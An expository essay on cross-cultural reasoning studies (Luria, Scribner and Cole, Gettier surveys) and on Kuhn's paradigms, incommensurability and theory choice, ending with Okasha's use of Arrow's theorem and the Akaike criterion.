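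The villagers least affected by the changes often refused at first to answer even the question about cotton. When the researchers pressed them to go by the words alone, they reluctantly gave the right answer. They refused almost entirely to draw conclusions about the bears. Educated people immediately answered both kinds of syllogism correctly. Yet Luria also found that illiterate peasants reasoned excellently, and by the rules of logic, about matters they knew. He concluded that they had not acquired the syllogism as a way to draw conclusions from unfamiliar premises.

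Luria's memoir gives typical conversations but no counts, so it does not establish how common each response was. His groups also differed in more than schooling, since organizers on collective farms had experience planning production and distributing labour. During collectivization, a peasant may also have had good reasons not to vouch for things he had not seen.

### Refusing a premise and rejecting a rule

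The villager in the problem about bears never accepted the premise that all bears in the far north are white, so he did not reject the rule of reasoning by refusing to answer. To reject the rule, he would have had to accept that premise, accept that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, and still not accept that the bears there are white. Carroll's Tortoise behaved like this. The villager even used the same rule to defend his refusal: nobody who hasn't seen the bears can say what colour they are, he hadn't seen them, and so he couldn't say.

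He declined to treat a stranger's statement as true for the sake of an exercise. Schools teach pupils to do this. When they read in a problem that a train leaves at noon and travels at 60 km/h, they learn to accept it without asking which train it is.

The American psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole tested this explanation in Liberia in the 1970s. In one problem, they told Kpelle villagers that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer, then asked whether Mr Smith was a Kpelle man. One farmer replied that he could not answer because he had never met Mr Smith. Scribner sorted people's reasons into "theoretic" ones, which relied on the premises, and "empiric" ones, which relied on what they knew of the world. Villagers without schooling gave many more empiric reasons. But when people reasoned from the premises, they nearly always reached the right conclusion,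 whether or not they had been to school.

Scribner suggested that logic problems are a genre, like folk tales, which people have to learn to recognize. This would explain why Luria's unschooled subjects often repeated a syllogism as a set of unrelated sentences, and turned "Precious metals do not rust" into a question or its opposite.

Luria could not tell whether schooling or literacy led people to justify their answers from the premises, because most people learn to read at school. Scribner and Cole could separate the two among the Vai of Liberia. Many Vai learned the Vai script at home from friends or relatives, others learned to read Arabic by studying the Qur'an, and others learned English at school. Schooling in English made people more likely to justify their answers from the premises, but literacy in the Vai script or Arabic had no comparable effect. The habit therefore seems to come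 from what teachers ask of pupils rather than from literacy itself.

### Formal and intuitive reasoning among students

Cultural differences in reasoning can also appear among people with many years of schooling. Ara Norenzayan and colleagues (2002) gave European American, Asian American, Chinese and Korean university students tasks in which a formal rule and intuition led to different answers. In one task, students decided which of two groups an object was more similar to. The object shared a single feature with every member of one group but had a stronger overall resemblance to the other. European Americans more often chose based on the single feature, while East Asians more often chose based on overall resemblance.

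Another task used valid arguments with implausible conclusions. One such argument was that everything made from plants is good for health, cigarettes are made from plants, and therefore cigarettes are good for health. The implausible conclusion made Korean students less willing to call such an argument valid, and it had less effect on the Americans. When letters replaced the familiar words, the two groups did about equally well. Across the experiments, differences appeared mainly where logic and intuition conflicted. The Korean students could apply the rule, but they gave more weight than the Americans did to what they already knew about the world.

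### What people in different countries call knowledge

The most extensive comparisons concern judgements about knowledge and use Gettier cases, named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. In one case, a man named Paul Jones believes that his wife Mary is in hospital because one hospital has admitted a Mary Jones. That patient is a stranger, but his wife happens to be in a different hospital.

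Most philosophers say that Paul does not know that his wife is in hospital. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that this judgement might be specific to Westerners. They gave American students a similar story about a man whose friend had replaced one make of American car with another. About three quarters of the students with a Western background denied that he knew she drove an American car. *Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015) reports that 43% of the students with an East Asian background and 39% of those with a South Asian background denied it. Each of these two groups had only 23 students, so the 43% was ten people.

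Later researchers could not reproduce the difference. *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, by Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey, lists three failed replications. In one, 85% of East Asian participants and 86% of white participants denied that the person in the case had knowledge.

Machery and colleagues tested people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages. They asked whether the person in the story knew, and later whether he knew or only felt as if he did. On the second question, between 65% and 95% of participants in each country said he only felt as if he knew. But on the first, almost two thirds of the Bengali speakers in India said he knew. The researchers suspect that the Bengali verb for "know", *jáná*, does not always separate knowing from believing. If so, these answers may reflect the language rather than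 a different standard for knowledge.

*The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, by Machery, Stich and colleagues, extended the comparison to 2,230 people at 24 sites, in 17 languages. According to Gonnerman and colleagues, the answers again varied little when people could say that Paul only thought he knew. When people were asked the plain question, majorities at 10 sites said he did know. Most of the Bedouin participants in Israel disagreed with philosophers about the case, but there were only 21 of them.

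In the largest recent study, Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024, *Registered Replication Report*) analysed answers from about 4,800 people in 19 countries and regions. Each participant read three stories. In each Gettier version, someone picks out a genuine thing without realizing that convincing look-alikes surround it. The researchers compared this version with one that has no look-alikes and another in which the person is fooled. The table gives the share of answers that credited the person with knowledge.

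| Story | No look-alikes | Gettier case | Fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darrel identifies an animal | 71% | 60% | 23% |
| Gerald sees a barn | 63% | 50% | 20% |
| Emma picks a diamond | 35% | 18% | 10% |

Participants credited people with knowledge less often in the Gettier version of every story, and this pattern hardly varied across research sites. The choice of story affected their answers far more than the site did. Even when the story mentioned no fakes, many participants denied that Emma knew she had a real diamond.

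These studies have a weakness as evidence about standards of justification. Machery and colleagues were asking whether justified true belief is enough for knowledge, so they excluded people who did not consider the beliefs justified. In the four-country study this left 245 of 521 participants. The exclusion therefore removed anyone who disagreed about justification. Hall and colleagues did not exclude people for this reason, although they did exclude nearly half their participants, mostly for failing comprehension questions. In 93% of the remaining answers, participants called the person's belief reasonable, again with little variation between sites.

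Hall's participants had almost fourteen years of education on average, and most were young. Their agreement is good evidence about students around the world, but weak evidence about people like Luria's villagers, who had never been to school. Across these studies, people differ most clearly in which premises they will reason from and how much weight they give to experience. The villager wanted to hear from an old man who had seen the bears, and the Azande wanted a second test on another chicken. Their basic inferences look much more alike. Nobody in these studies clearly accepted a set of premises, understood what followed from them by a simple rule such as modus ponens, and still rejected the rule.

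## How a paradigm fixes questions and acceptable answers

Schools teach pupils to accept a problem's premises for the sake of the exercise, which Luria's villagers had never learned to do. The American historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought that training in a science goes much further, because students who work through standard problems learn which questions deserve an answer and what a good answer looks like. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he called the achievements that guide a field in this way its paradigm, and argued that scientists who replace a paradigm change some of their questions and standards along with their theories.

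### Learning from solved problems

Physics students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but could not solve the problems at the end. Kuhn thought this showed that knowing a law is not enough. The students know Newton's second law, *f* = *ma* (force equals mass times acceleration), but they still have to pick out the forces and accelerations in each new situation. For an object in free fall, the force is its weight, *mg*, and the law becomes

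*mg* = *m* d²*s*/d*t*²,

where *s* is the distance fallen. For a pendulum of length *l* at an angle θ from the vertical, only part of the weight acts along the arc, and the law becomes

*mg* sin θ = −*ml* d²θ/d*t*².

Students usually get past the difficulty by seeing the new problem as like one they have already solved. Kuhn called such model solutions *exemplars*.

Researchers also work from exemplars. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another. Christiaan Huygens extended this to a swinging body by imagining it as many small pendulums that separate in mid-swing, whose common centre of gravity can rise only as high as it started. Daniel Bernoulli then applied the same approach to water flowing out of a tank. If the water leaving a hole at depth *h* in a wide tank could rise back to the level of the surface, its speed must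 be √(2*gh*). All these solutions use the principle "Actual descent equals potential ascent". Kuhn thought those words would mean almost nothing to someone who had not worked through the problems.

One sympathetic reader, Margaret Masterman, found at least twenty-two uses of "paradigm" in Kuhn's book. In a postscript written in 1969, Kuhn reduced them to two. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is an exemplar. In the broad sense, it is everything that the members of a specialty share and that explains why they understand each other and mostly agree. He renamed this the *disciplinary matrix* and described four of its parts:

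- *Symbolic generalizations* are laws such as *f* = *ma*, which members use in calculations without dispute.
- *Models* are shared pictures of what things are or resemble, such as gas molecules as tiny billiard balls.
- *Values* are the qualities members look for in a theory, such as accurate predictions.
- *Exemplars* are the solved problems found in textbooks, laboratories and journals.

A specialty may have only a hundred members, and they need not agree on everything. In the first half of the nineteenth century, chemists agreed that elements combine in constant proportions by weight but argued fiercely about whether atoms exist.

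Kuhn acknowledged a debt to Ludwik Fleck, who had described science as the work of *thought collectives*, groups whose members share a style of thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Fleck had already argued that scientists' problems, standards and concepts change together. He called an old concept of disease "incommensurable" with the one that replaced it. Fleck thought meanings shift gradually all the time, whereas Kuhn distinguished long stable periods from revolutionary breaks.

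### Puzzles, anomalies and revolutions

Kuhn called research within an accepted paradigm normal science, and compared it to solving puzzles. A jigsaw puzzle has a solution, so failing to find it reflects on the player's skill. It also has rules that require a solution to use every piece, picture side up, and leave no holes, so arranging the pieces into a striking abstract picture does not solve it. Kuhn thought that scientists likewise choose problems they can expect to solve with methods close to those they have, which helps explain why their fields advance quickly. Curing cancer or securing a lasting peace may matter far more, but these problems may not be puzzles, because they may have no solution.

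Scientists also have rules for an adequate solution. A physicist who builds an instrument to measure the wavelength of light must show from optical theory that the numbers it produces are wavelengths. Otherwise, colleagues may conclude that the instrument has measured nothing. In the eighteenth century, astronomers repeatedly failed to derive the Moon's observed motion from Newton's laws. Some suggested changing the law of gravity at short distances, which in Kuhn's view would have replaced the puzzle instead of solving it. In 1750 one of them found out how to apply the old law successfully.

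Some of these rules last only as long as a paradigm does. Kuhn thought that other rules have always bound scientists, such as the commitment to understand the world and to describe it with greater precision and scope. So even in 1962 he did not think that every standard depended on a paradigm. He also thought that scientists can follow an exemplar without agreeing on a rule behind it, as Kusch's particularists hold. Scientists start to argue about rules when they begin to doubt their exemplars.

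Those doubts can begin with an *anomaly*, a result that scientists expect their paradigm to explain but cannot fit into it. Scientists resolve most anomalies by ordinary means, but a few lead to a *crisis*, in which specialists lose confidence in the paradigm and someone proposes a rival. If the community adopts the rival after debate, a scientific revolution has taken place, and normal science resumes with new exemplars. Kuhn first wrote as though a crisis came before every revolution. In his postscript, he says that crises usually precede revolutions but don't have to, and that a new instrument or law from another specialty can cause a crisis.

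### Chemistry after Lavoisier

In the mid-eighteenth century, many chemists explained burning by *phlogiston*, a substance they thought all combustible things contained and gave off when they burned. They took a metal to be a kind of earth combined with phlogiston. Kuhn points out that, because they believed all metals contained it, they could also explain why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do.

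Burning a metal was a problem for this theory, because a metal that gives something off should get lighter, but it gets heavier. Doppelt (2006), in *Scientific Revolutions*, reports that no phlogiston chemist managed to account for the gain, despite serious attempts. Antoine Lavoisier attributed the extra weight to oxygen that the metal takes up from the air.

Lavoisier's followers could explain why metals gain weight when heated in air, but they could no longer explain why metals are alike, because they had given up phlogiston, the ingredient that all metals supposedly shared. According to Kuhn, chemists then adjusted their standards, and for much of the nineteenth century they did not fault a theory for failing to explain the qualities of compounds. Philosophers now call it *Kuhn loss* when scientists adopt a new paradigm and drop a problem that they could solve, or thought they could,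 under the old one.

Chemists probably lost no knowledge, since no metal contains phlogiston and the old answer was false. They did lose a good question, which chemists took up again in the twentieth century with the help of quantum mechanics. They now attribute metals' shine and conductivity to electrons that move freely through the solid. Lavoisier's successors had no means of answering the question, so they had good reason to postpone it, which is a smaller change in standards than declaring it unscientific.

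### The cause of gravity

Followers of Aristotle said that a stone falls because its nature drives it towards the centre of the universe. By the middle of the seventeenth century, many scientists thought that this explained nothing. The playwright Molière made fun of such answers with a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive potency". Scientists such as René Descartes wanted explanations in terms of small particles that differ only in size, shape, position and motion, and affect each other only by contact. This standard led Descartes, Huygens and others to study collisions between bodies, and Isaac Newton built their results into his laws of motion.

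Newton's theory of gravity then failed the test. Newton stated how strongly bodies attract each other, but not what makes them do so. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as an apple on a tree. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate towards the Earth at 1/3600 of the apple's rate, and its orbit shows that it does. To a follower of Descartes, an attraction that acts across empty space was still no better than a dormitive potency.

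According to Kuhn, some scientists rejected Newton's theory of gravity because it gave no mechanical cause for attraction, while others accepted it and looked for the cause, as Newton himself did. No one found a cause, but scientists could not do without the theory, so by about 1750 almost all of them had come to regard attraction as a basic property of matter and no longer required a mechanical explanation for it. This new standard was useful in other fields too. Once scientists studying electricity could treat attraction at a distance as a proper subject, they recognized that a charged body can charge another without touching it, and Benjamin Franklin used this to explain the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge.

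In the twentieth century, Albert Einstein explained gravitational attraction after all, by the curvature of space and time. Kuhn concludes that physicists returned to a standard closer to that of Newton's predecessors, and that abandoning it in the eighteenth century had neither raised nor lowered the standards of science. He says no external standard exists for judging the change. But in his own account, scientists accepted unexplained attraction because they could not do without Newton's theory, and much of its value lay in its predictions. Even someone who wanted a mechanical cause could check the calculation about the Moon. Both sides therefore shared at least one standard, accurate prediction, though it could not settle whether a theory must also provide a mechanism.

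### Arguing in a circle

Kuhn concluded that scientists normally judge work by standards they learned with their paradigm, but in a revolution they disagree about the paradigm itself. "Each group uses its own paradigm to argue in that paradigm's defence", he wrote. In the dispute over phlogiston, each theory did well on the problems its supporters thought most important. A phlogiston chemist could complain that Lavoisier did not explain the qualities of metals, and Lavoisier could reply that phlogiston did not explain their weights.

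Kuhn thought the arguments had value despite this circularity. By reasoning from the new paradigm, its supporters can show others what research would be like if they adopted it. This may be very persuasive, but it cannot compel people who refuse to "step into the circle". Kuhn also called the arguments only partly circular, and the example of the chemists supports this. Both sides weighed metals before and after burning, and phlogiston chemists accepted that they had to explain the gain in weight. They could have ignored it if their paradigm had supplied all their standards.

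Kuhn's best-known statement on the subject is that in the choice of a paradigm "there is no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community". This could be a description, meaning that a scientist who loses the argument has no further authority to appeal to, or a claim about correctness, meaning that a community cannot choose wrongly, which is much harder to believe. Kuhn's later remarks support the first reading. In the 1969 postscript, he insists that later theories are better than earlier ones for solving puzzles, and calls this view "not a relativist's position". He denies only that theories get closer to the truth about what the world contains. He thought, for example, that Einstein's general theory of relativity is in some important ways closer to Aristotle's physics than either is to Newton's.

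### What has no common measure

Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend borrowed the word "incommensurable" from mathematics. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. (If one did, √2 would be a ratio of whole numbers.) The two lengths can still be compared, since the diagonal is about 1.414 times as long as the side. Kuhn similarly said that incommensurable theories can be compared.

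In 1962 he used the word for several differences at once, and it helps to take them separately:

- *Problems.* Phlogiston chemists thought a theory of metals should explain why they are alike, and Lavoisier's successors did not.
- *Standards.* Followers of Descartes accepted only explanations by contact, and later Newtonians accepted attraction at a distance.
- *Meanings.* Ptolemy's followers counted the Sun as a planet but not the Earth, and Copernicus's followers counted the Earth but not the Sun.

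Scientists can disagree in one of these ways without disagreeing in the others. For example, two astronomers who use "planet" differently may both want a theory that predicts where Mars will be next month, while two chemists who mean the same thing by "metal" may disagree about whether a theory has to explain why metals shine.

Kuhn's most detailed argument about meanings concerns Newton and Einstein. In Einstein's theory, a body of mass *m* and speed *v* has momentum

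*mv* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. At low speeds the square root is almost 1, which leaves Newton's formula, *mv*. For the Earth, which orbits the Sun at about 30 km/s, the two formulas differ by about five parts in a billion. Many philosophers inferred that Newton's theory is a special case of Einstein's. Kuhn objected that the *m* in the simplified formula is still Einstein's mass, which can be converted into energy, while Newton's mass cannot. The derivation therefore explains why Newton's laws work so well, but what it yields are not Newton's laws.

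Feyerabend went further and held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that predictions from two incommensurable theories can neither agree nor conflict logically, even if they use the same words. He still thought that experiments could decide between such theories. Astronomers can read the position of Mercury from a telescope and see which theory's calculation comes closer, whatever each theory's supporters mean by "mass". A change of meaning can therefore make a logical derivation fail without preventing an experimental test.

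### Kuhn's local version and Davidson's objection

Kuhn later applied the term "incommensurable" only to meanings, and only to small groups of terms that people have to learn together, such as "force" and "mass". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the rule he relied on, the *no-overlap principle*, under which two terms for kinds of things may not apply to the same object unless one kind includes the other. For example, a dog can be a mammal but not a cat. A follower of Ptolemy therefore cannot add Copernicus's concept of a planet to the old list, because the Sun would be a planet under one concept and a star with planets around it under the other. In Kuhn's view, historians who want to understand Ptolemy have to learn his terms as they would a second language, rather than translate them, and keep the two languages apart.

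Commentators disagree about how much Kuhn changed his view of incommensurability. *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (1993) finds little in common between his original account and his later one. McDowell (2025) argues that the thesis was local from the start, and that Kuhn therefore developed it without weakening it.

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) attacks the idea that people could have concepts so different that no one could translate between their languages. He argues that if we cannot interpret any of a creature's noises, we have no good reason to think it is speaking at all. To call the noises speech, we would have to credit the creature with detailed beliefs and intentions, which we can hardly do without translating some of what it says. Davidson concludes that we need not speak of two conceptual schemes when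 we can interpret other people, and have no grounds to when we can't. He adds that Kuhn describes the science of the past very well in modern English, and suggests that Kuhn's scientists may be "only words apart" rather than living in different worlds.

Howard Sankey replies on Kuhn's behalf in *The Relativistic Legacy of Kuhn and Feyerabend*. If translation fails only for a few technical terms, the scientists who use them still share the rest of their language, so there is no reason to doubt that both sides are speaking a language. Someone can also understand a term that has no exact equivalent in their own vocabulary. A modern chemist can learn from old textbooks what "phlogiston" meant and when people used the word, though modern chemistry has no word with the same meaning.

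This reply works against Davidson's argument about total failure of translation, but it also limits what a relativist can take from Kuhn. Scientists who share most of their language can describe the same experiment and explain the terms they do not share. If they still cannot agree on which theory is better, something other than language must explain the disagreement.

### Whether meanings or standards matter most

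Israel Scheffler and Dudley Shapere, two of Kuhn's earliest critics, thought his argument rested on a claim about meaning. As Doppelt summarizes their reading, if a paradigm determines what all its terms mean, its supporters share no language with their rivals, and therefore no data, problems or standards. Scheffler and Shapere thought this absurd, because people with no common subject cannot disagree, and a physicist who gave up Descartes for Newton would be like one who gave up physics for neuroscience. The view also leaves no room for anomalies, which rivals must be able to recognize as the same observations.

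Scheffler added that people can mean different things by a term and still refer to the same object. One person may think of Venus as the evening star and another as the morning star, but both are observing the same planet. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam later supported this kind of reply with the theory that a word gets its reference from a causal link to the thing, not from a description. But *The Relativistic Legacy of Kuhn and Feyerabend* points out that reference can also change, because scientists' descriptions and later usage can affect it.

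In 1978 Gerald Doppelt proposed basing Kuhn's case on problems and standards instead. On this reading, rivals may share much of their language and data, and even some standards, and can give each other good reasons, but they disagree about how much those reasons count. The old and new chemists both valued theories that unify many facts, but Doppelt points out that they disagreed about which facts needed unifying. Someone who cared most about the qualities of substances had a reason to keep phlogiston, and someone who cared most about weights had a reason to drop it. Doppelt calls the result moderate relativism, meaning that accepting a winning new paradigm may be no more rational than keeping the old one.

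Doppelt's reading fits Kuhn's chapter on the nature of revolutions better. The chapter's accounts of chemistry and gravity are mainly about what scientists expected a theory to explain, and readers can follow them without learning a new language. But the moderate relativism is not secure. Doppelt acknowledges that scientists often eventually recover what they lose in a revolution, as they did with the qualities of metals. Critics such as Harvey Siegel argue that scientists usually have good reasons for changing their standards too, and that they can find these reasons among the beliefs they already share. Larry Laudan and, in later work, Shapere add that theories, methods and aims change at different times, so the ones that stay the same can help justify changes to the others.

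### How deep revolutions go

Kuhn applied the word "revolution" to events of very different sizes, including some that affected fewer than twenty-five people. In *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*, McMullin sorts Kuhn's examples by depth.

| Depth | Example | What changed | Did scientists change how they judge theories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Discovery of X-rays | Expectations about laboratory equipment | No |
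| Intermediate | Oxygen theory of burning | The main theory, concepts and problems of chemistry | Hardly |
| Deep | Copernicus to Newton | Theories of the heavens and of motion, and ideas of good evidence | Yes |

When Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, physicists learned that equipment they had used for years could produce an unexpected kind of radiation. They had to change some procedures, but they kept their theory of electromagnetism and did not argue about how to test whether the rays were real.

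In chemistry the theory itself changed. McMullin thinks that Lavoisier and Joseph Priestley, who defended phlogiston, still judged theories by the same sorts of criteria, though they may have weighted them differently. Kuhn says that the chemists changed a standard, but he and McMullin are probably talking about different things. Kuhn means the list of facts that a chemical theory had to explain, and McMullin means the ways of testing whether an explanation is right, so chemists could shorten the list without changing the tests.

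Between Copernicus's book of 1543 and Newton's *Principia* of 1687, scientists did change the tests. Galileo reasoned about idealized cases, such as motion without friction, and relied on measurement and mathematics in ways that Aristotelians considered illegitimate. Newton's followers then allowed a kind of explanation that Descartes's followers rejected as improper. McMullin suggests that science may have needed only one revolution this deep, since scientists still use roughly the methods that came out of it. He thinks relativity and quantum mechanics were less deep changes, although Einstein and Niels Bohr disagreed about what counts as good science.

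If McMullin is right, most revolutions offer little support for relativism, because the two sides already agreed on how to test their claims. Even in the deep revolution, the Aristotelians and their opponents had some common ground. McMullin describes how Galileo first attacked Aristotle's physics on its own terms, then offered an alternative that was more consistent and agreed better with observation, qualities an Aristotelian might also be persuaded to value.

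### Measuring paradigm change in publications

Researchers have recently looked for signs of paradigm change in large collections of papers. One common measure, the *disruption index*, uses citations. Let *N*ᵢ be the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, *N*ⱼ the number that cite both, and *N*ₖ the number that cite only its references. The index is

(*N*ᵢ − *N*ⱼ) / (*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ + *N*ₖ).

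A paper's disruption index is high when later authors cite it and stop citing the older work it built on, as one might expect of chemists who read Lavoisier and stopped reading about phlogiston. But authors also cite papers out of habit or deference, so citations are an indirect guide to what they think.

In *A Semantic Geometry for Uncovering Paradigm Dynamics via Scientific Publications*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured scientists' language instead. They used a language model to turn the titles and abstracts of astronomy papers into lists of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects get similar lists. They compared each of 668,979 papers with the average of its references and the average of the later papers that cited it. They called a paper "consolidating" if its references and the later papers resembled each other more than either resembled the paper, and "exploratory"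 if they resembled each other less than either resembled the paper. The exploratory pattern suggests that the paper led from one topic or vocabulary to another.

They classed 92.0% of the papers as consolidating, 0.8% as exploratory and the rest as in between. The classification changed little when the researchers replaced each average with a single central paper. This check matters because averages smooth out the peculiarities of single papers and so tend to look alike, which could inflate the consolidating group. The disruption index was above zero for 42.3% of exploratory papers and only 14.6% of consolidating ones, so the two measures partly agree. Consolidating papers also received more citations, and small teams were more likely than large ones to write exploratory papers.

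These figures fit Kuhn's view that scientists spend most of their time on normal science. They do not show whether astronomy has had any field-wide revolutions, because Liu and colleagues designed the method to detect local shifts around individual papers. A change of vocabulary also need not mean a change of standards. Astronomers who move from studying stars to planets around other stars will use new words, but may test their claims exactly as before. Words can also stay the same when theories or questions change. Physicists after Einstein kept the word "mass", and eighteenth-century Newtonians could keep writing about "attraction" after they had stopped asking for its cause.

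## How scientists choose between rival paradigms

Kuhn's remark that no standard is higher than the assent of the relevant community convinced some readers that he saw no good reasons behind a change of paradigm. According to a course note from the University of Pittsburgh (2011), it was Lakatos who accused him of making theory choice "a matter of mob psychology". Kuhn replied in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) that his critics had totally misunderstood him. Scientists do have good reasons, he wrote, and they largely agree on what makes a theory good. He picked out five qualities, which he came to call values:

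- *Accuracy*: what follows from the theory agrees with existing observations and experiments.
- *Consistency*: the theory contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories about related matters.
- *Scope*: its consequences go well beyond the facts it was designed to explain.
- *Simplicity*: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- *Fruitfulness*: it leads researchers to new phenomena, or to unnoticed connections between known ones.

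These values can serve as neutral standards because supporters of both paradigms accept them, and no one has to accept either theory first to do so. Kuhn denied only that they always settle the dispute. Each value is imprecise, so two scientists may reasonably disagree about, for example, which theory is simpler. The values can also conflict, and scientists may then disagree about which matters more.

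### Ptolemy and Copernicus, value by value

Kuhn used the choice between Ptolemy's and Copernicus's astronomy to show how the values work. In Ptolemy's system, the Sun, Moon and planets circle a stationary Earth. In the system Copernicus published in 1543, the Earth is one of several planets that circle the Sun.

Accuracy did not settle the choice between Copernicus's system and Ptolemy's. Kuhn says that Copernicus's was no more accurate until Johannes Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Norton (2021), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, thinks Copernicus did slightly better because he had newer observations, but adds that a follower of Ptolemy could have caught up by adjusting the old system. Kepler must therefore have had reasons other than accuracy for working on Copernicus's theory, and without them he would never have made it more accurate.

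Consistency favoured Ptolemy's theory over Copernicus's. Both theories were internally consistent, but Copernicus had no physics to replace that of his time, which relied on a stationary Earth to explain how stones fall, how water pumps work and why clouds drift slowly across the sky.

Simplicity favoured Copernicus's system over Ptolemy's in only one sense. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every two years it moves backward for a couple of months. Ptolemy explained this by putting Mars on a small circle whose centre travels around a larger one. Copernicus explained it by the Earth overtaking Mars, much as a slower car seems to slide backward when a faster one passes it. Copernicus needed one circle for each planet to explain these rough features of planetary motion, while Ptolemy needed two. But astronomers spent their time calculating exact positions, which took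 about as much work in either system.

Scope is harder to judge because both theories covered the same motions, but Copernicus's also gave the relative distances of the planets. Venus, for example, never appears much more than 46° from the Sun. If it circles the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, the line of sight from the Earth just touches Venus's orbit when this angle is greatest. The radius of Venus's orbit must then be sin 46°, or about 0.72, times the Earth's. In Ptolemy's system the same angle gives only the relative sizes of Venus's two circles, so astronomers needed a further assumption to compare its distance with those of other planets.

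Copernicus also noticed connections that Ptolemy's followers had to treat as coincidences. Mars moves backward over a larger arc than Jupiter does, and Jupiter over a larger arc than Saturn. All three planets are closest to the Earth when they rise at sunset. Both facts follow if the Earth moves around the Sun inside these planets' orbits. Revealing such connections counts as fruitfulness by Kuhn's definition, but most of what the theory led to, including the work of Kepler and Galileo, came too late to help an astronomer choose between the two systems in 1560.

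Such an astronomer could have chosen either theory without giving up any of the five values. Someone who mainly wanted astronomy to agree with physics had good reason to keep Ptolemy's theory, but someone who mainly wanted to explain the pattern in the planets' motions had good reason to reject it.

### Many acceptable rules or none

Kuhn concluded that there is "no neutral algorithm for theory choice", where an algorithm is a rule that ranks theories overall according to how well each does on each value. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that this conclusion could mean two different things. Kuhn meant that many rules are acceptable, each weighting the values differently, and that nothing singles out one of them as correct. But the conclusion could also mean that no rule meets even minimal standards of rationality.

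The claim that there are no acceptable rules for choosing between theories is more alarming than the claim that there are many. With many acceptable rules, two scientists can choose different theories and both be rational, but without any, it is unclear how either could be.

Okasha sets aside the imprecision of the values, because scientists can divide an imprecise value into precise ones. They might split "simplicity" into "fewest circles" and "least calculation", and would then only have to decide how much each should count.

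### Criteria as voters

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about combining many people's preferences into one ranking for society. Okasha applies it to science by treating values such as simplicity and accuracy as voters. Simplicity's vote is a ranking of the theories from simplest to least simple, and accuracy's vote is a ranking from most to least accurate.

An obvious way to combine the lists is by majority. In this invented example, three criteria rank three theories:

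| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

Theory A beats B on accuracy and scope, B beats C on accuracy and simplicity, and C beats A on simplicity and scope. Each theory therefore loses to another on two of the three criteria, so a scientist who followed the majority of criteria would keep switching from one theory to the next.

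Scoring theories by points avoids the circle, but the choice between two theories can then depend on how the criteria rank a third. Suppose a theory gets two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last. If three criteria rank the theories A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then B beats A by 7 points to 6. If the last two criteria ranked them B, A, C instead, then A would beat B by 8 points to 7, even though each criterion would still order A and B as before.

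Arrow showed that no cleverer method can avoid all such faults. Okasha restates Arrow's four conditions for a rule that ranks theories:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule produces a ranking however the criteria order the theories.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every criterion places one theory above another, the rule does too.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the rule orders two theories depends only on how each criterion orders those two.
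- *Non-dictatorship*: no single criterion fixes the overall order of two theories whenever it ranks one above the other.

If there are at least three theories, no rule satisfies all four conditions. The argument is short when there are only two criteria, say accuracy and simplicity. Suppose A is more accurate than B, B is simpler than A, and the rule ranks A above B. By independence, it must do so whenever A is more accurate and B is simpler. Now suppose the theories rank A, B, C by accuracy and B, C, A by simplicity. The rule still ranks A above B, and it ranks B above C because B is better on both criteria. It must therefore rank A above C, although A is better only on accuracy. By independence again, it must rank A above C whenever A is more accurate and C is simpler.

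Repeating the argument with other orders extends this result to every pair, which makes accuracy a dictator. If the rule had followed simplicity at the start, simplicity would have become the dictator. Ranking A and B as equal doesn't avoid a dictator, because the same steps would make accuracy decide every pair, including A and B.

### Ways around the theorem

Kuhn usually discussed choices between two theories, and with only two, majority voting satisfies all four conditions. But scientists often have more options. Even astronomy had a third system by the end of the sixteenth century, Tycho Brahe's, in which the Sun circled a stationary Earth and the other planets circled the Sun.

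An empiricist might always choose the more accurate theory and use the other values only to break ties. Okasha objects that measurements contain errors, so the theory that fits them best may not be the best theory. A complicated enough curve can pass through every point on a graph and still predict the next one badly, because it fits the errors as well as the trend.

A ranking gives the order of the theories but not how far apart they are. Okasha prefers an approach that the economist Amartya Sen developed for Arrow's original problem, which uses more information than rankings. Sen showed that society can avoid Arrow's result if it knows how much each person gains or loses and can compare one person's gains with another's. Measuring each person's gains on a separate scale is generally not enough.

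Statisticians use this kind of information when they choose between equations for a set of data. One method, the Akaike criterion, gives each equation the score

log-likelihood − *k*,

where the log-likelihood measures how well the equation fits the data and *k* is the number of adjustable constants in it. A straight line has two such constants and a parabola has three. If their log-likelihoods are −12 and −11.5, the line wins by −14 to −14.5. If the parabola's log-likelihood is −9 instead, the parabola wins with a score of −12. The parabola fits better and the line is simpler in both cases, so a rule that used only rankings would have to give the same answer twice. The Akaike criterion can give different answers because it sets an exchange rate between fit and simplicity.

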